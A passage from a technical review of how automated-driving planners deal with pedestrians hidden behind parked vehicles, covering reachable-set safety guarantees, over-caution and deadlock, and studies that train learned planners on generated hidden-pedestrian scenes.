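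The IEEE working group responsible for the standard states that the standard does not cover errors in perception and prediction, and does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. The group has since completed an amendment and a separate guide, IEEE 3321, on how to choose and validate the values.

### Reachable sets

A reachable set contains every place a road user could occupy by a given time, under stated limits on speed and acceleration. It replaces the single phantom with all the phantoms that the limits allow, which closes the gap in the running-child example. Applied to hidden people, the method updates one set, the places where somebody unseen could be, over and over:

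new hidden set = (old hidden set, grown by maximum speed × elapsed time) − area now visible

The planner then rejects any plan that could bring the car into contact with the set. For example, a car 4.5 metres long approaches a gap between parked vehicles at 6 m/s. Engineers have assumed that pedestrians move at up to 2 m/s, and the example considers only people who walk straight out of the gap.

1. Mark the unseen area. From 9 metres away, the car sees the ground in the gap out to 1.5 metres from its path. Everything further back belongs to the hidden set.
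2. Grow it. Half a second later, anybody in the set could be 1 metre closer, so its edge moves to 0.5 metres from the car's path.
3. Remove what is now visible and empty. The car is now 6 metres from the gap and sees the ground out to 2 metres. Nobody is there, so the edge of the set moves back to 2 metres.
4. Test the plans. At a steady 6 m/s, the car's front reaches the gap after 1 second and its rear clears it after 1.75 seconds. Somebody at the edge of the hidden set could be in the car's path after 1 second, so this plan fails. Braking now passes, because the car needs 5.25 metres to stop, including the half-second delay, and has 6.

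If the planner works in cycles of 0.2 seconds, driving on for one more cycle would take the car 1.2 metres further and leave too little room to stop, so it has to start slowing immediately. It could have driven on if it had seen that the gap was clear out to 3.5 metres, because a person further back would arrive after the car's rear had passed. Graubohm and colleagues leave out people who run into the side of the car, and on their criterion a clear view of little more than 2 metres would be enough. Counting side collisions makes the car much more cautious because it has to see further, to distances where much of the pavement may be hidden.

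Real streets need the same calculation in two dimensions. *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark* divides the ground into a grid and grows the hidden set by a disc whose radius is the distance a pedestrian can cover in one time step. It treats any grid square the set touches as wholly occupied, so rounding can only make the set too large, which delays the car but does not endanger anyone.

*Tackling Occlusions and Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer, 2018) tested an early version of the approach at three simulated intersections. The planner avoided every collision with hidden obstacles and still made reasonable progress through traffic. *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) added traffic rules to the calculation, so that the sets contain all acceptable movements of both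 visible and hidden road users. *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties* (Theunisse, 2024) reports that researchers have since tested the approach on a real car with hidden pedestrians and cyclists.

### What the guarantee covers

The proof works by induction. Before the car commits to the next stretch of a plan, the planner checks that from the end of that stretch it could still carry out a fallback, usually full braking, without touching any reachable set. If no new plan passes, the car carries out the fallback that passed in the previous cycle. So at every moment the car has a safe manoeuvre available, and it never drives into a road user who behaves as the model allows. The guarantee depends on these conditions:

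- The car starts in a state from which a safe fallback exists.
- The sensors detect everyone in their line of sight, and ground that looks empty is empty.
- Nobody moves faster than the assumed maximum, and hidden road users obey any traffic rules that the engineers built into the sets.
- The brakes act within the assumed delay and with the assumed force.

Nyberg and colleagues formally assume the first condition and the accuracy of the reachable sets. They also assume perfect perception within the line of sight. The remaining conditions come from the car's motion model and the limits on those sets.

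These guarantees can fail in several ordinary situations. Graubohm and colleagues mention that children on bicycles or roller skates can move faster than a running adult. A child might also jump out of a parked car, which a model of the spaces between cars does not include. If the sets assume that pedestrians give way outside crossings, the guarantee does not cover a child who fails to do so, just as in RSS.

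Even when the conditions hold, the guarantee does not cover every collision. *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception* calls a guarantee weak if it only ensures that the car can stop, since other road users may still run into the stopped car. For a pedestrian, this is usually milder than being hit by a moving car, but a car that stops in the middle of an intersection could cause a serious crash between vehicles.

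Simulations that build in the same assumptions as the guarantee will normally confirm it. A master's thesis from Chalmers University of Technology, *Robust MPC-based Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving under Occlusion*, tested a planner that uses reachable sets on hidden pedestrians and vehicles. The collision rate fell from over 10% with the ordinary version of the planner to 0%. This is useful evidence that the method works as designed, but not that the assumed limits match how people behave on a street.

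### Over-caution and deadlock

A car must drive more slowly to keep the guarantee, and Graubohm and colleagues measured how much more slowly in simulation. Their car drives down the narrow street from the previous section, which has a 30 km/h limit, and passes three parked camper vans only 0.325 metres away. They ran the simulation with no allowance for hidden people, with moderate assumptions (a pedestrian at 1.6 m/s, a one-second delay and a deceleration of 6.5 m/s²), and with extreme ones (a sprinter, a very slow reaction and black ice).

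| Assumptions about hidden people | Time for the whole street | Average speed past the vans | Lowest calculated limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No allowance | 16.8 s | 8.33 m/s | none |
| Moderate | 29.1 s | 2.86 m/s | 0.46 m/s |
| Extreme | 76.0 s | 0.52 m/s | 0.0064 m/s |

Even under the moderate assumptions, the car brakes uncomfortably before each van and passes it at less than walking pace. These assumptions still don't cover a running child or an icy road.

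The previous section's formula helps show which assumption is responsible. For a car passing the walking child at 1 metre, halving the braking force halves the limit from 3.5 to about 1.8 m/s, so the car can still move. If the child may run at 10 km/h, no speed is low enough, because the child reaches the car's path before the brakes act. A one-second delay would also rule out every speed, but engineers can measure and shorten that delay, whereas they can only assume how fast a hidden child moves.

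The same arithmetic explains a calculation by Mobileye that Graubohm and colleagues quote. If hidden pedestrians may move at the limit of human ability, a car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s even 5 metres away from the parked cars. A person running at 10 m/s covers those 5 metres in half a second, which is the whole of a typical delay. The required speed is so low because the planner combines a high maximum speed with the assumption that somebody is always at the nearest hidden point, already moving at that speed. Each of these conditions could occur, but the planner assumes that they occur together at every gap.

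In the worst case, the car stops permanently. Narksri calls this deadlock and studies it at blind intersections, where the hidden road users are vehicles. The car must enter the intersection to see further along the crossing road, but the planner keeps the car from entering until it can see further, because a fast vehicle might be coming. The same can happen beside parked vehicles, where the hidden set retreats only when the sensor moves forward, and the planner holds the car still until the set retreats. In dense parking, a car that creeps past one gap then faces the next one.

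Narksri avoids the deadlock by assuming that an approaching driver who can see the car's nose may react to it, so the car can edge forward until it is visible. He based the drivers' behaviour on 232 crossings of blind intersections by 18 people. In simulation, his planner crossed an intersection of narrow roads where a conventional worst-case planner stopped indefinitely. The assumption is weaker for pedestrians, because a young child chasing a ball may not look, even though an adult who sees a bonnet edging past a van may well wait.

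Graubohm and colleagues see two options. Cities could remove the hiding places next to the road, or the public could accept that some of these collisions are unavoidable. They think developers shouldn't decide alone which collisions a car need not prevent.

### Keeping track of empty space

Some planners are over-cautious partly because they recalculate the hidden set from scratch at each step, so every place the sensors can't see at that moment must be treated as if it might contain someone moving at full speed. *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking* points out that human drivers also use what they saw a moment earlier. Orzechowski and colleagues had already named tracking unseen areas as the next step for their method.

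The update in the numerical example does this automatically, since it grows the old set instead of drawing a new one. Suppose a car driving at 8 m/s is 8 metres from the front of a van. That is its stopping distance, so it has to commit to stopping or passing, and its rear would clear the front of the van in about 1.6 seconds. Without tracking, the planner has to assume that somebody might be right behind the van's front corner, 1 metre from the car's path. At 2 m/s they could be in the path in half a second, so the car must brake. But if the sensors showed one second earlier that the ground there was clear out to 5.5 metres from the path, anyone beyond that could have come only 2 metres closer since then, to 3.5 metres. They would need 1.75 seconds to reach the path, which is longer than the car needs to pass, so it can keep its speed under the same assumptions about pedestrians.

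In *Foresee the Unseen*, Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) developed such a method for hidden obstacles of any shape and orientation. Theunisse then rebuilt it for a small wheeled robot and tested it at an indoor intersection, with two other robots as traffic. With tracking, the smallest gap between two passing vehicles that the robot would accept for crossing fell from 3.9 to 2.7 metres.

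These figures assume perfect sensors. Theunisse also measured the robot's errors in sensing, positioning and steering, and made the planner allow for them by shrinking the area it counted as visible and enlarging the space it reserved for the robot. The smallest gap then rose to 6.7 metres without tracking and 4.7 metres with it. Tracking still reduced the gap by about 30%, but the robot with tracking was now more cautious than the robot without it had been under perfect sensing.

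In one test, a vehicle parked beside the robot's lane just before the intersection blocked the robot's view of the crossing road. In the hardest version, the planner that assumed perfect sensors crossed in all seven attempts with tracking and in none without it. Once Theunisse included sensor errors, tracking no longer helped, and the robot crossed only when he moved the parked vehicle half a metre back from the intersection. Errors in measuring the visible area were the main cause of this decline. He also had to assume that there were no vehicles in the robot's own starting lane, because otherwise the calculation allowed imagined vehicles behind the robot to drive through it, and the robot froze.

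*Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) extends the method so that vehicles tell each other by radio which areas they have observed, which can help a car that has had no earlier view of a place itself. In the simulated crossing from *Overcoming the Fear of the Dark*, described in the previous section, the planner that tracked hidden areas had already cut its speed by 65% when the pedestrian came into view.

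### Planning for what the car may see next

A planner can also account for what the car will see later. If a car is 15 metres from a gap, the planner doesn't yet need to establish whether the gap is empty, provided that the car's sensors will see into it while the car can still stop. Contingency planners therefore prepare more than one course of action. *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a method that plans two paths through a blind intersection from the same starting state, an exploratory path and a fallback.

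*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst*, published by Nyberg and colleagues in July 2026, extended this idea to a tree of possible speed profiles. From the car's current state, their planner samples many accelerations and decelerations for the next stretch of time, then samples again from the end of each, for several levels. The planner keeps a branch only if two conditions hold. The "hope" condition requires no collision if visible road users move as predicted and no hidden one appears. The "prepare" condition requires that the car could still brake safely from the end of the branch, whatever any visible or hidden road user did within the limits.

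The hidden set along each branch depends on what the sensors would see from there, so a speed that gives the car a better view in time can leave it more options. The planner gives each branch a penalty that rises with jerk (sudden changes in acceleration) and with the difference from the target speed. After each level, it groups the surviving branches by speed and keeps only the one with the lowest penalty in each group. The car follows the complete branch with the lowest penalty, and the planner repeats the procedure every 0.2 seconds.

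The test simulated a single-lane road over a crest, with no pedestrians. The car starts at 14 m/s and aims for 15 m/s. Its sensors reach 50 metres at first, but only 15 metres near the crest. Beyond the crest, the road is clear in one version and has a stationary vehicle on it in the other. The car can brake at 5 m/s². Assuming a delay of one 0.2-second planning cycle, the stopping-distance formula gives about 11 m/s as the highest speed from which it can stop within 15 metres.

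Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of the planner. The first applied only the "hope" condition, stayed close to its target speed, and could not stop in time for the hidden vehicle. The second added a safety filter that checked each plan against the hidden set but did not influence how the planner chose its plans. After two seconds without intervening, the filter triggered emergency braking, whether or not a vehicle was there. The car stopped just in time when there was one, but when the road was free, it sped up again sharply until the filter intervened once more. The third version, the full tree planner, slowed early and smoothly, never needed the filter, and stopped for the hidden vehicle.

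So the second and third versions were equally safe in this test, and the tree improved the ride. Nyberg and colleagues show this with speed and acceleration curves for one scenario in two variants, with no travel times or repeated trials. They also chose an easy kind of hidden road user. Every other vehicle on the road is ahead of the car and cannot reverse, so the worst case is a vehicle standing still just out of sight. A pedestrian beside the road is harder to plan for because they can move into the car's path after it has committed to passing, and the set of positions a hidden pedestrian could occupy grows sideways into the lane.

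The method isn't restricted to vehicles, so the guarantee would also hold for pedestrians under the same conditions. But the tree does not relax any worst-case assumption. If a child may run out at 10 km/h from 1 metre away, every branch that takes the car past the van at a useful speed fails the "prepare" condition, and the planner can only crawl or stop. Nyberg and colleagues suggest replacing the single hoped-for future with several, weighted by learned probabilities. This would change how the car ranks the permitted plans, but the worst-case check would still determine which plans are permitted, unless engineers also gave the hidden child a probability in that check.

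## Learned planners and the shortage of examples

Engineers train a learned planner on recorded driving, so it needs no written limit on how fast a hidden child might run. In practice, the planner learns little of the care that drivers take near parked vans, though in principle it could learn this from the recordings. This is mostly because of how the training works.

### Rare events in an average

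In imitation learning, the network predicts the path that the recorded driver took next. Training then adjusts the network to reduce its average error over all N recorded moments:

average loss = (loss at moment 1 + loss at moment 2 + … + loss at moment N) / N

Suppose a child runs out from behind a van in one of a million moments. The network's path goes 10 metres too far in that moment and is off by 0.1 metres in every other. The child's moment adds 10/1,000,000 = 0.00001 metres to an average of 0.1. Eliminating that error would lower the average by 0.01%, while a 1% improvement in ordinary lane keeping would lower it a hundred times as much. If the loss squares each error, the child's moment accounts for about 1% of the total, which is still easy to neglect.

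Collecting more of the same data does not change the ratio. Ten million moments would contain ten such children and ten times as much uneventful driving. *RedLight-VLA* (2026) reports that most frames in a driving log show a car keeping its lane at nearly constant speed, so the network trains on few controlled stops or sudden brakings. *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (2019) explains that extra data can even make driving worse, because the variety in a dataset may grow more slowly than its most common behaviour.

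*"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles* (Liu and Feng, 2022) treats the shortage of examples as a problem of noise. Training uses a sample of driving moments to estimate how to adjust the network. If only a fraction ρ of those moments, the critical ones, carries information about safety, the rest add noise to the estimate but no signal. Liu and Feng prove that the variance is then at least 1/ρ times what it would be if engineers sampled only critical moments. With ρ at one in a million, the same precision takes at least a million times as much data. The proof assumes that ordinary and critical moments produce adjustments of similar size, which they think fits best early in training.

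One remedy is to train only on critical moments, but these are hard to find. Liu and Feng note that crashes alone are not enough, because the network also needs near misses in which the car responded correctly, and that much of a crash recording may contain nothing critical. Hidden pedestrians make the search harder, because the most important moments come before the pedestrian emerges and look like any other drive past a van.

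Further training on ordinary driving can weaken a planner's response to hazards. *ReactBench-AD* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) edited real camera images so that a pedestrian or a stationary car blocked the road ahead, and compared each planner's path with and without the edit. One planner it tested, ReCogDrive, is a vision-language-action (VLA) model, a network first trained on images and text and then adapted to produce driving paths. Its developers released a version from each of its three training stages. At speeds below 20 km/h, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead, seeing the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by 5.0 percentage points after the first stage, 1.4 after imitation learning and 0.6 after reinforcement learning. Over the same stages, its score on ordinary driving rose from 84.1 to 90.8. The first two versions also differ in the part of the network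 that outputs the path, so training may not explain all of the first drop.

### Caution without a visible cause

A driver might slow beside a van because they know there is a school behind it, or because they saw a child on the pavement ten seconds earlier. The recording shows only a van, an empty road and a car that brakes. In another recording, a different driver passes a similar van at full speed. A network trained on both gets nearly the same images with two different speeds, so it learns to predict a speed in between. If one driver in 20 slows from 8 to 6 m/s for reasons the cameras miss, the prediction with the smallest average squared error is 7.9 m/s.

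The network may also pick up the wrong cue. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019), in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, point out that a network trained by imitation learns which observations accompany the expert's actions, whether or not those observations caused the actions, so giving it more information can make it drive worse. In the well-known "inertia problem", a network that receives the car's speed learns that a stopped car stays stopped. Near a van, a network could similarly learn that a car already slowing keeps slowing. That rule fits the recordings very well, but it never makes the car begin to slow.

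*Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) argues that more data cannot fix this, because in the classic cases a network can solve the training problem exactly by copying the misleading input. The paper adds that some researchers instead blame the feedback between a network's actions and its later inputs, and that the problem remains unsolved under either explanation.

In simulation, engineers often train a driving network on demonstrations from a program instead of a human driver. The program reads the position of every road user directly from the simulator, so it brakes for a child behind a van even when the network's cameras show only the van. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) limited this program to what the network's sensors could pick up, and also made it brake for nearby visible hazards and drive more slowly in poor visibility. Training on the new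 demonstrations raised the network's score from 22.5 to 34.1 out of 100 on a benchmark of long simulated routes, and from 83.6 to 84.9 on one of short routes. The program itself drove no better than before. Because *LEAD* combined these changes, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from limiting what the program could see.

An expert planner with no information about hidden people gives consistent training examples, but it has no reason to slow for a van that might hide someone unless someone programs it to. *Safe2Drive* (Sahu, Panda and colleagues, 2026) tested the improved LEAD planner, which had scored 94.7 on the short-route benchmark, on 15 simulated routes with hidden road users, including a child behind a stationary bus. LEAD collided on nine routes, and SimLingo, a camera-only planner, collided on six. Fifteen routes are too few to rank the two planners, and some involve blind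 corners instead of parked vehicles, but both planners did far worse than their benchmark scores would suggest.

### Drifting away from the recordings

Imitation training covers only situations that the recorded drivers got into. Suppose they all passed a row of vans at about 7 m/s, but under the network's control the car speeds up by 0.2 m/s every second. After five seconds the car is doing 8 m/s. None of the recordings show a car passing vans at that speed, so the network has no example of how to correct it. In the earlier table of impact speeds, approaching 1 m/s faster adds almost 2 m/s to the impact speed.

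The usual answer is to let the network drive in simulation and train it on the situations its own driving leads to, with a teacher supplying the correct action. *OPTED* (2026) describes one such method, which raised one planner's closed-loop score from 26.5% to 41.8% and another's from 3.9% to 37.1%.

### Trial and error

Reinforcement learning avoids part of this problem because the network learns from the consequences of its own driving, but it still has to encounter hidden pedestrians during training. If a simulator hides a child behind one van in 10,000, the network passes about 10,000 vans for each chance to learn from a hidden child.

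Engineers can put children behind vans more often in training, but this changes what the network learns. Suppose the reward subtracts 1 point for each second of delay and 1,000 points for hitting a child. Suppose also that the car will hit any child behind a van unless it slows down, which adds three seconds. If there is a child behind one van in 10,000, driving on loses an average of 0.1 points per van and slowing loses 3, so the best policy is to drive on. If there is a child behind every second van, driving on loses an average of 500 points, so even stopping for a minute at each van, which loses 60, would be better. Whether the network learns to rush past vans or stall at them depends on the penalty and the frequency, both of which engineers choose.

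Some planners avoid a collision by passing before the other road user reaches their path. Ma and colleagues tested a learned planner called LatentDriver on hidden cyclists while varying the time between emergence and contact. In 29 situations it avoided the cyclist when it had one second but hit them when it had three. In the one-second cases it was typically about a second ahead of the reference car, so it had probably gone by before the cyclist arrived. In a test with only the short warning, these cases would have counted as successes. The reinforcement-learning baseline of Chen and colleagues also had uneven results. It never hit a pedestrian who appeared suddenly, yet collided in 27.5% of runs overall.

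Another obstacle is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen actions that the network already tries. In one common method, the network proposes a group of paths for the same scene, and training reinforces those that score above the group's average. If all the paths hit the pedestrian and get the same score, the network learns nothing. If a network brakes hard in one attempt out of 1,000, only about 3% of groups of 32 will include such an attempt. Theodoridis and colleagues tested the imitation-trained version of ReCogDrive on 300 scenes in which an object blocked the road, using groups of 32 paths. Only 26.3% of the groups would have changed the network, and only 1.3% would have reinforced a safe path.

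Reinforcement learning can produce the right behaviour if the reward explicitly encodes it. *Offline Reinforcement Learning using Human-Aligned Reward Labeling for Autonomous Emergency Braking* (2025) describes a planner whose training labels assign a risk of 0.5 to a zebra crossing hidden by a van. In one simulated drive, the planner braked sharply on the approach, waited while pedestrians crossed, and moved off only when the crossing was clear. The car also detected a pedestrian on the road as it approached, so the van may not have been the only reason it slowed.

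### Braking for people in plain view

Many learned planners respond weakly even to visible pedestrians. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) took 246 real street scenes with a pedestrian near the car's path, erased the pedestrian from the images, and compared the plans of six planners with and without the person. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a metre of where that person later walked. Restoring the pedestrian shifted the plan by at least half a metre, and away from the person, in only 15 of these cases (1.9%). On average, a filter that made the scene look like night changed the plans more than the pedestrian did. The recorded car was stationary in most of these scenes, so Yang and colleagues set the planners' speed input to 4 or 8 m/s. That makes the inputs somewhat artificial, though the few suitable cases at the recorded speed gave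 about the same rate.

Theodoridis and colleagues got a similar result by adding people instead of removing them. For four of their six planners, seeing the pedestrian raised the share of safe plans by at most 2.1 percentage points, even with two seconds' warning. The other two, both versions of Nvidia's Alpamayo, did better, but their best result with a standing pedestrian still left 62% of the plans unsafe. The Alpamayo planners write a short explanation before they output a path. When a pedestrian was in the way, they usually wrote that the car should slow or stop, but most of their paths did not slow it enough.

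So two things are missing for hidden pedestrians, slowing before emergence and braking after it. Ordinary recordings contain few examples of either.

### Building the missing scenes

Luo and colleagues made the examples themselves by adding parked vehicles and hidden pedestrians to streets they rebuilt from nuScenes, a public set of recorded drives. They used 100 of these streets for training, 20 for development and 20 for the final test. Each pedestrian walks or runs out from the far end of the parked vehicle.

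The final test has 200 such scenes with 200 paired controls. A fifth of the pedestrians are children, and at least half of all pedestrians run at 2.8 m/s (10 km/h), the speed used in the earlier examples.

A rule-based program acts as the teacher. It follows the recorded route and does the following:

1. Before the car's front reaches the parked vehicle, it slows at 2 m/s² to 4 m/s (14 km/h), whether or not anyone is hidden there.
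2. When a pedestrian emerges, it holds 4 m/s for a reaction delay of half a second, then brakes at up to 8 m/s² to stop a metre short.
3. It waits until the pedestrian is 1.5 metres past the middle of its route, waits another half second, and speeds up again.
4. If nobody emerges, it carries on at 4 m/s past the point where someone might have crossed, then returns to the recorded speed.

Luo and colleagues rendered camera images along the teacher's drive and trained the planners to reproduce the teacher's path from those images. They kept only scenes in which the teacher can stop by braking at no more than 8 m/s². A car that drives like the teacher can therefore avoid every collision in the test, which excludes cases where a child runs out too close for any braking to help.

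### The failure map

The teacher's numbers also determine how hard each scene is. At 4 m/s, a time to collision of d seconds puts the crossing point 4d metres ahead. The reaction delay uses up 2 metres and the safety margin 1 metre, which leaves 4d − 3 metres for braking. Stopping from 4 m/s then takes a deceleration of

a = 4² / (2 × (4d − 3)) = 8 / (4d − 3)

This gives a deceleration of 1.6 m/s², a gentle stop, for the longest warning in the test (2.00 seconds) and 5.7 m/s² for the shortest (1.10 seconds). Luo and colleagues sorted the scenes into four groups by time to collision. After each round of training, they measured the planner's failure rate in each group on the development scenes, and they call these four rates a failure map. They counted a scene as failed if any of the planner's paths from around the time when the pedestrian emerged would hit the pedestrian.

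Each group's share of the planner's new training scenes is proportional to its failure rate on the map. If the rates are 90%, 80%, 50% and 20%, from the shortest warning to the longest, the groups would get about 150, 133, 83 and 33 of 400 new scenes. Each group has a minimum weight of 5%, so none drops out.

The first round used 500 new scenes and each later round 400, each with a paired control. To keep the planner's ordinary driving from getting worse, 80% of the training data in every round came from the original recordings. Luo and colleagues kept a newly trained version only if it beat the previous one on the development scenes, braked needlessly in at most 10% of the control moments, and lost at most a tenth of its accuracy on ordinary driving.

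They trained three planners this way for five rounds. AutoVLA and ReCogDrive are VLA models, while LAW is a camera-based planner of a different design that does not take the car's own speed as input.

### What changed after five rounds

The table gives the open-loop results on the test scenes. The collision-free rate is the share of 1,089 test moments at which the planned path avoids the pedestrian. These moments run from half a second before the pedestrian emerges until the teacher has almost stopped. The braking column shows how often a planner's path at the moment of emergence was more than a metre shorter than in the paired control. Progress compares the distance planned in the control scenes with the teacher's.

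| Planner | Collision-free rate | Slows before the parked vehicle | Brakes after emergence | Needless braking in controls | Progress in controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, before | 0.261 | 0.100 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.751 |
| AutoVLA, after | 0.579 | 0.575 | 0.115 | 0.013 | 0.914 |
| ReCogDrive, before | 0.390 | 0.297 | 0.045 | 0.001 | 0.884 |
| ReCogDrive, after | 0.765 | 0.631 | 0.185 | 0.001 | 0.733 |
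| LAW, before | 0.967 | 1.000 | 0.035 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| LAW, after | 0.791 | 0.872 | 0.550 | 0.006 | 0.872 |

LAW had the best collision-free rate before any training because it hardly moved. It covered 11% of the teacher's distance in the control scenes and braked needlessly every time. Training lowered its collision-free rate but made it a much better planner.

AutoVLA and ReCogDrive improved mainly by slowing before they reached the parked vehicle. Their braking after the pedestrian emerged barely improved, and even after five rounds they planned a clearly shorter path in fewer than one in five cases. Camera coverage may explain some of this. Luo and colleagues count the pedestrian as having emerged once any of three cameras shows them, but ReCogDrive uses only the front camera, which may not show the pedestrian yet. However, AutoVLA uses all three cameras and did no better.

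The result is odd, because Theodoridis and colleagues taught ReCogDrive to brake with little trouble. As a training example, they calculated the path of a car that brakes just hard enough, at up to 8 m/s², to stop a metre before the obstacle. They trained only the part of the network that outputs the path, for 276 steps. Seeing the obstacle raised the share of safe plans by 0.5 percentage points before this training and by 41.4 points after it. ReCogDrive's score on ordinary driving fell from 86.2 to 86.0. The trained model also braked for standing animals, which were not in the training scenes.

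The mix of training data might explain the difference. Scenes with a dangerous obstacle made up a third of the data used by Theodoridis and colleagues. In Luo and colleagues' mix, scenes with a pedestrian made up only 11 to 14%, and many of those samples came from before the pedestrian appeared. The obstacles also differ, and a person standing in the middle of the lane is easier to notice than one who has just stepped out from behind a van. Neither team tested which of these differences matters.

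The failure map contributed less than the new scenes did. Luo and colleagues trained additional versions of ReCogDrive for the same number of steps on evenly distributed or randomly chosen scenes, and these reached a collision-free rate of about 0.69, against 0.751 with the map. Since the planner's rate was 0.390 before this training, the new scenes produced roughly five-sixths of the gain without the map.

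### How braking for everything raises the score

Luo and colleagues also trained ReCogDrive without the paired controls. Its collision-free rate rose from 0.751 to 0.944, but its progress in the control scenes fell from 0.669 to 0.224 of the teacher's distance. It had learned to brake for parked vehicles in general. It also became worse at detecting when a pedestrian had emerged, with a braking score of 0.035 instead of 0.165.

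The measure of needless braking rose from 0.003 to just 0.050, well within the 10% limit for an acceptable planner, because it is calculated from only the first half-second of each plan. A planner that travels less than a quarter of the normal distance could therefore pass the safeguard meant to exclude it, and only the progress figure shows the problem.

The collision-free rate favors driving slowly everywhere for another reason. Up to 200 of the 1,089 test moments fall half a second before emergence, when scenes with and without a pedestrian look exactly the same. A planner that intends to stop at every van will pass all of these, while one that intends to drive past a van at 4 m/s when no pedestrian is in sight, as the teacher does in the control scenes, will fail many. A planner that reacts only to what it sees may therefore be unable to score much above about 0.82, and higher scores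 deserve some suspicion.

Training has the same flaw. At moments before emergence, the teacher's recorded path already includes the stop for a pedestrian whom the cameras cannot yet see, which is the mismatch that Nguyen and colleagues set out to remove. The control scenes don't correct this because, according to Luo and colleagues' list of sample times, they supply examples only from the moment of emergence onwards. The flaw may be harmless or even useful on the road, since a car that plans to stop and then finds the space empty can make a new plan and drive on, much as the contingency planners of the previous section do. But some of what looks like anticipation in the scores could come from this leaked information.

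### From fixed moments to complete drives

Open-loop training made AutoVLA more dangerous once it controlled the car. In Luo and colleagues' closed-loop drives, the planner makes a new plan every half second and the simulator carries out the first step. A passage is safe if the car gets past the crossing point without hitting anything or leaving its route.

| Planner | Stage | Pedestrian collisions | Safe passages | Progress in controls |
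|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | Before training | 0.356 | 0.595 | 0.948 |
| AutoVLA | After open-loop training | 0.749 | 0.227 | 0.978 |
| AutoVLA | After closed-loop training | 0.123 | 0.785 | 0.915 |
| ReCogDrive | Before training | 0.436 | 0.153 | 0.747 |
| ReCogDrive | After open-loop training | 0.098 | 0.429 | 0.788 |
| ReCogDrive | After closed-loop training | 0.049 | 0.859 | 0.954 |
| LAW | Before training | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.041 |
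| LAW | After open-loop training | 0.000 | 0.227 | 0.985 |
| LAW | After closed-loop training | 0.018 | 0.423 | 0.962 |

After the training that doubled its open-loop score, AutoVLA's collisions also doubled. Drift from the teacher's driving is a likely cause, since every training example showed the view from the teacher's position at the teacher's speed. Once AutoVLA drove itself, it could reach the van at a speed that was not in any training example of that scene. Luo and colleagues conclude only that open-loop gains do not necessarily carry over to continuous driving.

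Each planner then trained for two more rounds on situations from its own simulated drives. The teacher supplied the path it would have taken from each situation, and the planner learned to copy it, without any reward. AutoVLA's collision rate fell to 0.123, about a third of its original value. ReCogDrive also got past the crossing point far more often. LAW rarely hit anyone, but it still failed to get through in more than half of the drives.

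These results cover few streets, with the 163 closed-loop pairs drawn from 19 reconstructed scenes and the 200 open-loop pairs from 20. Luo and colleagues accounted for this in the open-loop results by repeatedly resampling the scenes, which puts AutoVLA's collision-free rate between 0.214 and 0.311 before training and between 0.543 and 0.617 after it. The improvement is clear, but the last three rounds are hard to tell apart. Resampling the test scenes does not show how much the results would vary between training runs.

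### Five trials on a real van

Luo and colleagues also installed ReCogDrive in a full-size Ford van and tested it in an empty parking lot. A helper pulled a child-sized dummy on a wheeled board out from behind a parked vehicle. Each version drove five trials with the dummy and five without, and a trial counted as a safe passage if the safety driver did not have to brake.

| Version of ReCogDrive | Safe passages | Speed when the dummy appeared | Time to the crossing point | Speed lost after that |
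|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 of 5 | 3.98 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.96 m/s |
| After open-loop training | 4 of 5 | 2.87 m/s | 3.6 s | 1.71 m/s |
| After closed-loop training | 2 of 5 | 4.36 m/s | 1.9 s | 0.77 m/s |

The two trained versions ranked in the opposite order in simulation. Luo and colleagues suspect that closed-loop training concentrated on the first step of each plan, because the simulator carries out only that step, and that the later steps got worse. This may have mattered more on the van because its computer took about 0.8 seconds to produce a plan. The first step covers only half a second, so the van probably had to rely on the later steps by the time a plan was ready.

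No version brought the van to a complete stop. At 3.98 m/s, a car that brakes hard after a 0.8-second delay needs only about 4.2 metres to stop, and the untrained version had roughly 7.6 metres. It failed because it braked too gently, so a shorter delay alone would not have been enough.

With only five trials each, a split at least as uneven as 1 of 5 against 4 of 5 would turn up by chance about one time in five, even if the untrained and open-loop versions were equally good. For 4 of 5 against 2 of 5, it would happen about half the time. The trials also differed. Multiplying the typical speed by the time available suggests that the dummy appeared about 10 metres ahead of the open-loop version, but less than 8 metres ahead of the untrained one. The driver also had to judge whether to step in. The speeds are more informative than the success counts, and they agree with the simulation, where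 the open-loop version's advantage also came mostly from slowing early.

Luo and colleagues tested AutoVLA and LAW only by checking what they would have done with images recorded on the test track. AutoVLA's collision-free rate rose from 0.559 to 0.740 after open-loop training, but its progress in the controls fell from 0.969 to 0.629. LAW braked needlessly at every control moment, before and after training. What a planner learns from reconstructed streets evidently does not always transfer to real camera images.

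### Other generated examples

Ma and colleagues took their training examples from the search program that looks for a safe manoeuvre in each generated encounter. They trained LatentDriver further on an equal mix of these manoeuvres and ordinary recordings, and compared it with a version that had the same amount of extra training on recordings alone. They tested both on 484 new encounters in which hidden pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles came into view while a collision was still avoidable. The version trained on the mix collided in 23.7% of them, and the version trained on recordings alone collided in 78.4%.

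The safer version drove more slowly. With the hidden road users removed, it covered 58.4 metres in eight seconds, against 71.1 metres for the version trained only on recordings. Its lower speed explains only part of the improvement, because its collision rate was still 35 percentage points lower in the encounters where it would have driven at least as far as the other version. Only 37.8% of its runs counted as fully successful, partly because it often arrived late or never triggered the hidden road user.

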